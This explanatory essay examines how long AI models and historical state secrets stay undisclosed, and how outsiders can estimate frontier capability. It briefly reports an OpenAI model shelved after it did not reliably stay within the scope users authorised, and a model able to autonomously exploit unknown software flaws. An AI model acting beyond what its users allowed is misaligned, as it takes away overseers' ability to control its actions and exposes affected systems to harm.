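# How far private development runs ahead of public announcement, and how to estimate current frontier capabilities

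## What is being estimated, and why public information trails it

The organisations that develop a new technology usually know what it can do before anyone else does. An AI company trains a model and uses it in-house before selling access to it. A drug developer holds trial data before publishing them, and a military laboratory may never publish at all. Regulators, investors and independent researchers therefore judge what is possible today from a record that is out of date, mostly without knowing by how much. The problem is most serious for dual-use technologies such as AI, biotechnology and robotics, which serve both beneficial purposes and military or otherwise harmful ones.

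People often claim that research runs years ahead of publication. This can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

In the mildest case, results are known before they are published. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that staff at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before their rival DeepMind published them. These laws are rules for dividing a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data.

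A stronger version of the claim is that companies have working systems before customers do. In 2025, an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* treats that case as typical and argues that companies increasingly keep systems well ahead of public ones inside their labs.

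The boldest version of the claim is that secret programmes have abilities nobody outside suspects. This has some precedent. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) lists satellites, lithium-iodine batteries and the internet among the radical innovations that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived. But the fact that a company sells a model some months after training it is not evidence that a government has had a better one for a decade.

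### Frontiers and lags

"The state of the art" can mean three things. The *internal frontier* is the most capable system or result that exists anywhere on a given date, disclosed or not. The *documented frontier* is the best capability that public evidence shows to exist, whether or not outsiders can use it. The *released frontier* is the best capability that outside customers or researchers can use.

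OpenAI's olympiad model pushed the documented frontier past the released one, because people could read about the model's result but could not use the model. Similarly, Buck notes that Anthropic published evaluation results for its Mythos model a month after deploying it internally, but did not release it. The released frontier can occasionally be ahead of the documented one, since a released model may have an ability that nobody has noticed yet.

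Two delays separate these frontiers. The *disclosure lag* is the time from when a capability first exists to when public evidence shows that it does. The *release lag* runs from the same starting point to when outsiders can use the capability. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability, on some stated scale, between the internal frontier and the documented or released one. The gap can grow even if the lag stays the same. Buck points out that if AI progress speeds up, being two months behind may mean missing far more than it does now.

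Nobody, including insiders, sees the whole internal frontier. Employees learn only some of their own company's secrets, because companies keep teams apart, and they hear about competitors' unreleased work late or as rumour. Developers can also misjudge what they have built. ChatGPT's reception seems to have surprised even the people who worked on it, and Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to discover some of their systems' abilities only by using them at work. It is therefore hard to say when a capability first existed, and an outsider can usually hope to date only when somebody noticed it.

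### One model's route to the public

AI development has overlapping stages. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Post-training then refines it for particular uses, and engineers build the finished model into a product. Deployment can begin well before customers have access. Stix and colleagues define *internal deployment* as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it.

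Take an invented model, Heron, with invented dates in 2027.

| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | First result: a partly trained version solves problems no earlier system could | Internal frontier moves |
| 20 March | Training ends | |
| 1 April | Internal deployment: staff use Heron for coding and research | |
| 12 April to 20 May | Evaluation of abilities and risks | |
| 1 June | Announcement, with test scores | Documented frontier moves |
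| 15 July | Release to customers | Released frontier moves |
| 5 August | An independent group publishes its own measurement | Evidence becomes firmer |

Heron's disclosure lag is 118 days and its release lag is 162 days. Measured from the end of training, they are 73 and 117 days. Both starting points are valid, but lags are only comparable across developers if they are measured from the same one. Estimates for real models also vary with the starting point, though by less. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Stix and colleagues count six months of internal availability before release, while Buck counts about seven months from the end of pre-training.

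Meanwhile, the developer keeps working. Suppose Heron's successor produces its first result on 10 July. Customers who get Heron five days later are already using the developer's second-best model, and the August measurement describes a model the developer has already surpassed.

The sequence can also stop early or change order. A company may never release a model, or may announce and release it on the same day. Staff may start using a model before anyone has tested it properly, which is one of Stix and colleagues' main worries.

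### Why the delays exist

State secrecy is the most extreme cause. Scientists who do classified research cannot make full use of peer review and publication, as FAS's *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* explains, so agencies show the work to a limited audience with security clearance. In 2013 the US intelligence community founded a classified journal of cybersecurity research. The public eventually got only the redacted tables of contents of its first three volumes, after a Freedom of Information Act request.

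A more ordinary reason for companies to keep quiet is that competitors read what they publish. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

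That wording covers two motives, both of which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give others a roadmap for going faster, which would make the risks worse. Both are reasons for the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one influenced the decision. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's findings harder to check.

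The practice of withholding findings because they are dangerous predates AI. Situational Awareness, an essay series on advanced AI, quotes the account in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb of a meeting of physicists who had just seen early data on nuclear fission. Edward Teller recalled urging Niels Bohr to support continuing the research without publishing it, so that the Nazis would not learn the results and build a bomb first. Bohr insisted that secrecy must never enter physics.

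Safety testing and serving cost, by contrast, mainly delay release. A developer can publish a model's scores while still building its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. That work takes time, and the company's own staff may be using the model throughout. Cost matters most for reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before answering and so need more computing power per use. A company can spend heavily on a single mathematics contest and still be unable to offer the same performance to millions of customers at a price they would pay.

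Peer review and patents delay disclosure more at universities and biotechnology firms than at AI companies, which can post results on their own websites. A journal sends a manuscript to referees, who may ask for new experiments, and months can pass before it appears. Authors can avoid much of that wait by posting a public draft, called a preprint. Inventors also have a reason to stay silent at first, because in many countries publishing an invention before filing for a patent forfeits the right to one. Patent offices then generally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so patent records lag too.

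### What shortens them

Competition is probably the strongest pressure to release models sooner, though people who study AI companies disagree about its effect. Buck thinks that companies now tend to release models fairly soon after training and evaluation because rivals are close behind, and that OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months. Stix and colleagues expect rivalry to have the opposite effect eventually. Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a developer might gain more from keeping its best system private than from selling access, and secrecy would also stop competitors from learning from it.

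The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since Buck also expects longer delays if one company pulls clearly ahead. A company loses customers by waiting when a rival is a few weeks behind, but with a secure lead it loses much less and may gain from the secrecy.

Scientists also want credit for being first, and companies raising money want to show investors what they have. Both are reasons to disclose early and to exaggerate, so an early announcement is not always good evidence that the capability exists.

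Some disclosure happens without the developer's consent. Buck reports that researchers occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important proprietary information, and that friends at one AI company are often a good source of gossip about another. A secret finding can also become public when another group discovers it independently and publishes it. Groups that had been keeping the Chinchilla scaling laws secret could no longer do so once DeepMind published them. Long delays are harder to sustain when many people are working on the same problem, because any group that has the finding can publish it.

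### Outside evaluation takes longer still

Independent measurement adds further delay. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators get access to a model, use a small set of tasks to find which supporting software brings out its abilities, and then run it six times on each task in a larger set. They check the roughly 1,000 runs for cheating and technical failures, and repeat some of them. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models because its own capacity is limited. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable systems.

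Broader studies can fall much further behind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assessed the risks from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR's companion assessment, published the same day, covered newer internal models, but it depended on access that few evaluators get.

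The same thing had happened in the spring. On 8 May METR published a review of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The same day, METR added a newer Anthropic model, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to its public chart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so its list of things AI cannot do describes 2025 systems. These delays don't make the studies wrong, but readers need to know the date of the models as well as the date of publication.

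### Two scales for capability

A capability gap needs a scale, and two are in wide use for general AI systems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one score per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, together with a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, such that

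expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability near that point. In Epoch AI's example, moving from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score on ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, which is equally difficult but has a shallower slope, the same increase raises the expected score only from 39% to 59%.

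The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models' scores can shift slightly as new data come in. Epoch AI says a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that any existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, and Epoch AI itself calls the assumption that one number can capture capability over-simplified. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify for an ECI, so an unreleased model has no public ECI unless its developer releases enough results.

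The other scale, the *time horizon*, expresses capability in human working time. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually take much less time than people on the tasks they can do.

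The number is less exact than it looks. In January 2026 one of the original researchers, writing for METR (2026), cited an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary by type of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. The test has too few hard problems at the top of the range, and since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is a particular problem for measuring the most capable unreleased systems.

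## What secret state programmes show about long delays

The idea that governments hold technology decades ahead of anything public rests largely on a few declassified programmes. Four of the best known are public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; differential cryptanalysis, a code-breaking method that IBM kept quiet after talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Colossus computers of the Second World War; and the F-117 stealth aircraft.

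These cases involve two delays that are easy to confuse. The first lasts until the government admits what it had, and the second lasts until outsiders independently discover the same thing and publish it. The first is usually longer, but a state stops being ahead of open research once outsiders can do the same thing, even if it says nothing about its own work for another twenty years. Independent rediscovery also ends the disclosure lag, whoever had the capability first.

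### Public-key cryptography

Before the 1970s, anyone who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key. For armed forces, this meant handling huge amounts of key material. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an account of his work at GCHQ, Ellis recalls that the need for a shared secret seemed obvious to everyone, including him, until he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only a masked signal, and the two callers would not have to agree on anything in advance.

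The trick works because the recipient takes part in the scrambling. Ellis proved that written messages could be scrambled in a similar way and set out the proof in an internal report of January 1970. He had no practical method, and his number theory was weak by his own account, so he left colleagues to find one.

In November 1973, Clifford Cocks found a method in which the recipient picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message, written as a number, to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. Undoing this requires P and Q, and nobody knows a fast way to recover them from a large N. In a small example where P is 5 and Q is 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The recipient, who knows the factors, can raise 18 to the fifth power and divide by 7, which leaves the original message, 2, as the remainder.

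Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested the general idea publicly in April 1976. A year later, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman wrote up the RSA algorithm, which differs from Cocks's mainly because it lets the recipient choose the power. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. GCHQ was therefore a little over six years ahead on the idea and under three and a half years ahead on a working scheme, but it kept them secret for about 28 and 24 years respectively.

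The lead may have been even smaller for one method. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ cryptographer, wrote an internal paper in August 1976 on a way for two people to agree a key over an open line. Diffie and Hellman published almost the same method that November. Williamson had thought of it well before he wrote that paper, but after his first report in January 1974, so his lead was less than three years.

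Outsiders also moved faster once they had started. GCHQ needed 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's scheme, while the open researchers got from Diffie and Hellman's suggestion to RSA in 12. Merkle and Hellman also devised a scheme based on the knapsack problem. Ellis concedes that nobody in the closed community had anticipated it, though he adds that such schemes turned out to be weak. He won't discuss applications, so it's hard to say how much practical use Britain got from being first.

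### Differential cryptanalysis

IBM kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, secret for much longer. Around 1974 its engineers designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds and mixes in part of a secret key each time. In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then studies the difference between the results. The attacker works with differences because mixing the same key into both messages leaves the difference between them unchanged.

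A statistical bias remains in DES's S-boxes, the small lookup tables that turn six bits into four. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a certain difference produce the same output difference. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give two. An attacker can follow such biases through many rounds to work out which keys are likely.

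Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team that designed DES, wrote that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and built the S-boxes to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team withheld its reasoning because publishing it would have revealed the attack and weakened an American advantage over other countries. Many outsiders suspected that the team was hiding a deliberate weakness in the cipher.

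Parts of the idea appeared publicly in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. That July, Biham and Shamir (1990) reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and any version of up to fifteen rounds faster than by trying every key. They later extended the attack to the full sixteen-round cipher, but it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's machine, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

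IBM's knowledge became public only after the rediscovery. Biham and Shamir write in their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, that Coppersmith revealed it shortly before the manuscript went to the publishers. Rediscovery therefore took about 16 years, and disclosure no more than 20.

Outsiders took 16 years to find this attack and under four to find Cocks's scheme, perhaps because they lacked a good target for the attack. According to the same book, FEAL, a newer cipher from the Japanese telecoms company NTT, prompted the first version of the attack. DES had been public all along, but IBM had designed it to resist this kind of analysis.

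### Colossus

Colossus was a series of British electronic machines that helped break high-level German codes. The first ran in December 1943, according to the official statement reproduced in *The COLOSSUS* (Randell, 1980), and the government stayed officially silent until October 1975. Penn Engineering's *Did You Know?* (2025) dates the public introduction of ENIAC, the American electronic computer, to 14 February 1946. By that measure, Britain's lead lasted a little over two years, while the government's official silence lasted almost 32 years.

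Randell describes ENIAC as specialised towards numerical calculation and Colossus towards a particular type of logical operation. ENIAC therefore ended Britain's lead in building large electronic computers, but not necessarily its lead in breaking codes. The ENIAC group went on to design EDVAC, a practical computer that could store its own program. Two of the Colossus engineers visited that group in 1945 but could tell their hosts nothing about Colossus.

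John Mauchly, who had helped to build ENIAC, learned about Colossus at a conference in 1976, according to the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. The government let Randell describe Colossus there as a computer but made him leave out the code-breaking, according to Williams (2018) in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project*. Much of the archive was still classified when GCHQ released more images for the machine's 80th anniversary in 2024, according to The Record's *GCHQ celebrates 80th anniversary of world's first digital computer*. The 32-year figure is therefore the delay until the first official disclosure, and full disclosure took longer.

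### The F-117

Stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them difficult for radar to detect, were much harder to keep secret. Lockheed's demonstrator, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977, according to Lockheed Martin's *F117 Fast Facts*. Less than three years later, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told reporters that the technology existed and worked, according to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reports that he admitted that, after a series of leaks, denying the programme was no longer credible.

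The secret had nearly come out earlier. According to a document released by the CIA, the editor of the *Armed Forces Journal* wrote a fairly detailed article about the programme in June 1978, within months of the first flight, using only unclassified sources, but withheld it at the Pentagon's request.

The F-117 stayed secret for longer than its technology. Air Combat Command's *F-117A Nighthawk (Retired)* dates the aircraft's first flight to 18 June 1981 and its entry into service to October 1983. The public first saw a photograph of it in November 1988, according to Air Force Materiel Command, more than seven years after the first flight. By then, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, two fatal crashes and a legal dispute had revealed some details.

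There is no clear date for independent rediscovery. The German company MBB worked on a faceted stealth fighter from 1981 to 1987 and reached the stage of a piloted wind-tunnel model. Jeziorski, in *Flight*, quotes the programme's former leader as claiming that the design "very probably" had better radar characteristics than the F-117. But MBB began after Brown's announcement, and knowing that something works makes it considerably easier to copy. MBB's project was also secret, so the public learned nothing from it at the time.

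Aircraft also differ from ciphers because rivals who understand the principle must still manufacture the aircraft, so publishing an idea ends a lead sooner in mathematics than in manufacturing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth* describes the principles of stealth as widely understood by the time rivals had had 13 years to study the F-117 from a distance, yet the US Air Force still valued the technology highly.

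### Two clocks compared

| Capability | First existed | Independent public rediscovery | Official disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key idea | January 1970 | April 1976 (6 years) | 1997 (28 years) |
| Working public-key scheme | November 1973 | April 1977 (3 years) | 1997 (24 years) |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 or earlier | 1990 (at least 16 years) | By 1994 (about 20 years) |
| Large electronic computer | December 1943 | February 1946 (2 years) | October 1975 (32 years) |
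| F-117 aircraft | June 1981 | None clearly dated | November 1988 (7 years) |

A programme can stay secret long after its lead has ended. Britain kept Colossus secret for 32 years, until the 1970s, but it had broken up most of the machines decades earlier and was no longer ahead of commercial computers. GCHQ likewise kept its work on public-key cryptography secret for two decades after RSA had erased its lead.

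Differential cryptanalysis is much better evidence for a long hidden lead. IBM and the NSA knew about this important technique for 16 years before open researchers did. One such case shows that long leads can happen, but gives little evidence of how often they do.

### What made the silence possible

For most of the twentieth century, governments employed nearly everyone who worked seriously on ciphers. Ellis explains that cryptography gets its full value from keeping adversaries ignorant, so its professionals discussed their work only with one another. Few people outside government could have rediscovered their results. That began to change in the mid-1970s, when academics took up the subject, and GCHQ's lead in public-key methods disappeared soon afterwards.

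Everyone who broke codes at Bletchley Park signed the Official Secrets Act, and according to the BBC, officials had the Colossus design papers and most of the machines destroyed. Staff also kept secrets from one another. When Bletchley first asked the engineer Tommy Flowers for help, his division head was not told, according to Randell, and the people who wired the panels could not work out what the circuits were for. As late as the 1970s, the prime minister, Edward Heath, turned down a request to release more information because the wartime operation still had "important current implications".

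These organisations also did not need to reveal their secrets to attract customers. GCHQ had no need to advertise, and the F-117's only buyer already knew about it. IBM did have a commercial product, and the full DES algorithm appeared in print, but the company could sell the cipher without explaining why its tables were designed as they were.

### Secret from whom?

A state can keep a programme secret from its own public while a rival learns about it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, became public when the United States used them in August 1945. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Energy Department history, dates the first report Moscow received of Anglo-American bomb plans to September 1941, almost a year before the army set up the organisation that ran the project. Soviet intelligence knew of the plans nearly four years before the American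 public did. German and Japanese officials heard rumours, but their spies never infiltrated the project.

The Soviet Union knew that the project existed and also obtained detailed weapon designs, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on from the Los Alamos laboratory. Its first bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was virtually identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. OSTI estimates that espionage saved the Soviet programme at least 12 to 18 months, so without the spies the American lead would probably have been five years or more. According to one account in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, Soviet scientists saved time by avoiding approaches that the Americans had already tried without success. They would still have built a bomb without this help, but it would have taken longer and cost more.

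The public took decades to learn how badly the secret had leaked. Theodore Hall, a second physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, was publicly identified only in the mid-1990s, when the government released intercepted Soviet messages. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) reports that declassified material revealed a fourth spy at the laboratory, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. So even a well-documented gap between a secret programme and the public is weak evidence of the size of the gap between two governments.

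### The secret programmes nobody remembers

Historians write about secret programmes that worked, which makes secret programmes in general look more successful than they were. A reader can't tell from a list of successes, such as Joseph and Poznansky's, how many other secret projects failed.

Suppose a government runs 100 secret projects, to use invented numbers. Seventy produce no lead over outsiders, 25 produce a two-year lead, and five produce a ten-year lead, so the average lead is one year. If historians later write about all five projects with ten-year leads, five of those with two-year leads and none of the failures, the average lead in their histories is six years. Projects that are still secret could mean that the histories understate the average instead, but we can't assume that those projects were all great successes.

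Some failures do survive in the record, usually because a researcher found them while studying a success. Randell learned from his interviews about Colossus that Flowers's team had spent about six months building a switching machine for Bletchley before finding that somebody had badly underestimated the speed it needed. He also describes an American machine, conceived by the engineer Vannevar Bush, that ran "in a desultory fashion" for years. Another recorded failure is MBB's stealth fighter, which never flew.

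Secrecy can make a programme worse. Before the war, Flowers worked on a device that used sound to find the range of aircraft. He was cleared for radar, so he knew the device would probably be obsolete before anyone finished it, but he could not tell the others on the project, which Randell records as an embarrassment for him. This is a reason not to assume that a secret project is ahead, since the people on it may not know things that others already know.

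### Could a government secretly lead in AI?

AI lacks most of the conditions that protected the secrets of GCHQ and Colossus. Private companies employ most of the leading researchers and own most of the computing power. They have products to sell, and several of them work on much the same problems. An employee who leaks usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit rather than prison, and gossip already travels between companies. If a government agency found a much better way to train a model, one of these companies would probably find it too, and probably in less time than a handful of academics took to rediscover Cocks's scheme.

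The best argument on the other side is that a government can have a secret lead without its own research community. IBM and Lockheed were private companies, and so was Engineering Research Associates, which delivered a secret electronic computer called ATLAS to the US Navy in 1950 and later sold a commercial version. A government could ask an AI company for early access to a model, or for a private version with fewer safeguards and extra training on classified data.

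IBM is the closest precedent, because it sold a product and let anyone inspect the whole algorithm, yet kept the knowledge behind its design secret for well over a decade. Leading AI companies usually reveal far less about how their models work than IBM revealed about DES, so if one of them shared a secret with an intelligence agency, its silence would not look unusual to outsiders.

The US government's reliance on commercial AI is evidence against it having a broad lead over private developers. In the summer of 2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security work. That December, it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini. In February 2026, it fell out with Anthropic, which refused to drop restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and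 fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out.

The staff platform is weak evidence against a secret government model, since a department that had one would still want an ordinary model for ordinary work. Contracts are a little stronger, though the officials who sign them might not know what another agency has. The dispute with Anthropic is stronger still, because it concerned military uses and reached people senior enough to have known about a better government model if there had been one. If they had one ready to use, they would have had much less reason to argue over Anthropic's terms and probably wouldn't have needed months to replace its products.

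Size also makes a frontier AI programme harder to keep secret. Colossus used about 1,500 valves and fitted in a room. A general-purpose frontier AI model needs a very large number of specialised chips, a data centre with a great deal of electricity, and researchers whose colleagues would notice them leaving private companies. The Manhattan Project shows that a government can hide an enormous project from its own public in wartime, but not that it can hide one from a determined rival. A stolen model would also be easier to exploit than a stolen bomb design, because the thief could run a copy on existing computers without first producing plutonium.

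A government that controls its companies more tightly than the US government does could keep more of their work from the public. It still couldn't stop companies in other countries from finding the same methods.

A secret government model that is years ahead of the companies at general tasks therefore seems unlikely. Early or unrestricted access to a company's unreleased model is much more plausible, but that would put the government ahead of the public only by roughly the company's release lag, plus whatever the agency's adaptations add. Code-breaking, hacking and the analysis of intercepted messages are harder to judge. Agencies have data and specialists in these fields that no company can match, a specialised system can be much smaller than a general one, and the purchase of commercial chatbots is almost no evidence of what agencies can do there. If a government has an AI lead of several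 years, it is most likely to be in a field like these.

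## How long frontier AI models have stayed undisclosed

The recorded delays in disclosing AI models range from about one month to about ten months, whereas state secrets in cryptography and aviation lasted for years or decades. Few delays are on record because developers seldom say when they finished training a model. The dates they do give mark different stages of development, so the table below counts from the earliest date on which the model, or the method behind it, clearly existed.

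| System | Earliest known date | First public evidence | Release | Disclosure lag | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (history) | 9 October 2015, end of a private match | 27 January 2016 | None | 110 days | No release |
| GPT-4 | About August 2022, end of pre-training | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| Q*, later o1 | November 2023 or before | November 2023 (press reports); September 2024 (results) | September 2024, as o1-preview | At least 10 months to results | At least 10 months |
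| o3 | 20 December 2024 or before | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Unknown | At least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, start of internal use | By 27 March 2026 (leak); 7 April (results) | 9 June 2026, as a successor model | 31 days to the leak, 42 to results | 105 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 or before | 28 September 2026 (press report) | Shelved | Unknown | No release date |

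The delays start from such different events that an average of either lag would mean very little.

Buck and Anders count the seven months GPT-4 stayed undisclosed from the end of pre-training. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) notes that OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and further refinement in that time, so the model was not finished when pre-training ended. Still, much of what made GPT-4 impressive was probably already there. Buck says he would have liked to know at the time that the model was qualitatively more intelligent than people might have expected.

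OpenAI's reasoning work took the longest to become public. Press reports described a project called Q* in November 2023, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Whether this was a ten-month disclosure lag depends on how far the press reports count as disclosure. Outsiders knew in 2023 that Q* existed, but they had no reliable test scores and couldn't tell how much it mattered. OpenAI may also have had only a promising method at that point, in which case part of the delay was ordinary development.

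OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train models that reason in written steps. Buck has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about this method.

OpenAI announced o3, a later reasoning model, 117 days before releasing it. Epoch AI's model table dates its publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. For most models in the table, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the two dates are identical. Outsiders usually see a model's scores on the day they can start using it, so the disclosure lag and the release lag are equal. They can't tell from that date how long the company had the model beforehand.

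Even a statement from the developer can leave the gap between training and release unclear. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models under that name, the original in June 2024 and an improved version in October. The gap was about two to five months if he meant the original, or about six to nine if he meant the update.

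Google DeepMind's best-known early case is its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in a private match that finished on 9 October 2015. The company announced the win 110 days later, on 27 January 2016, when the journal *Nature* published its paper, and never released the program. This is closer to how a university discloses a result than to how OpenAI launched GPT-4. Google DeepMind still publishes some systems without releasing them, such as its AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as published on 8 May 2026 and unreleased.

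GPT-6.1 Astra may never be released. OpenAI began releasing its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. A limited set of organisations got it first, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. On 28 September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI had therefore tested a successor and shelved its release at most 25 days after the first customers got GPT-6.

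### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos is the best documented of these cases, and its two lags differed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a long account of the model's test results and risks, gives the date when internal use began, which developers usually leave out. Because early signs in training had pointed to a very capable model, Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had held such a review. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, and the system card came out on 7 April, 42 days later rather than the one month that Buck and Anders give.

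The 42-day gap is also a minimum, because staff saw those early signs before 24 February. But Anthropic first gave its staff an earlier version of the model, and most of the published results describe the final version. Some of the abilities in the system card may therefore have existed for less than 42 days when the card was published.

The public learned about Claude Mythos sooner than Anthropic intended, because a misconfigured publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone. They included a draft blog post announcing that training had finished. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) had described the draft by 27 March, 31 days after internal use began. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers and called it the most capable it had built. METR was also testing an early version that month, according to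 The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A few outsiders had therefore used Mythos before Anthropic published any results.

Most people still couldn't use Mythos. Anthropic decided against a general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It offered Mythos to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic said its formal safety policy did not require these restrictions. Cost may also have played a part. In the leaked drafts, Anthropic described the model as very expensive to run and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release. It's hard to know how long the company would have waited for either reason alone.

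The public got a comparable model on 9 June, 105 days after internal use began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a single new model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use, but its filters detect requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has the relevant filters removed, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

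The 105-day figure is therefore too long for some purposes and too short for others. Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview by early April, and the public got a model of that class for most ordinary work in June. Anthropic had held the model back because of its hacking ability, and for hacking the lag continued after June because the public release had that ability blocked. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits, and only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. Fable 5, with its filters, performed about as well as Opus 4.8.

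Withholding Mythos may even have led Anthropic to disclose it sooner, because a company that asks software maintainers to prepare for a new kind of attack has to tell them what the attack looks like. Anthropic would have had much less reason to publish a detailed account of the model's capabilities if it had withheld the model to preserve a commercial lead.

### Two estimates of the usual delay

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guesses that the public typically hears about a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first exists. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* gives this range without a calculation. GPT-4 fits the range comfortably and the reasoning work behind o1 falls just outside it, while Mythos came out much faster. Kokotajlo says the essay had been in his drafts for a year, so his estimate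 of the current gap may describe the period of GPT-4 and o1 better than 2026.

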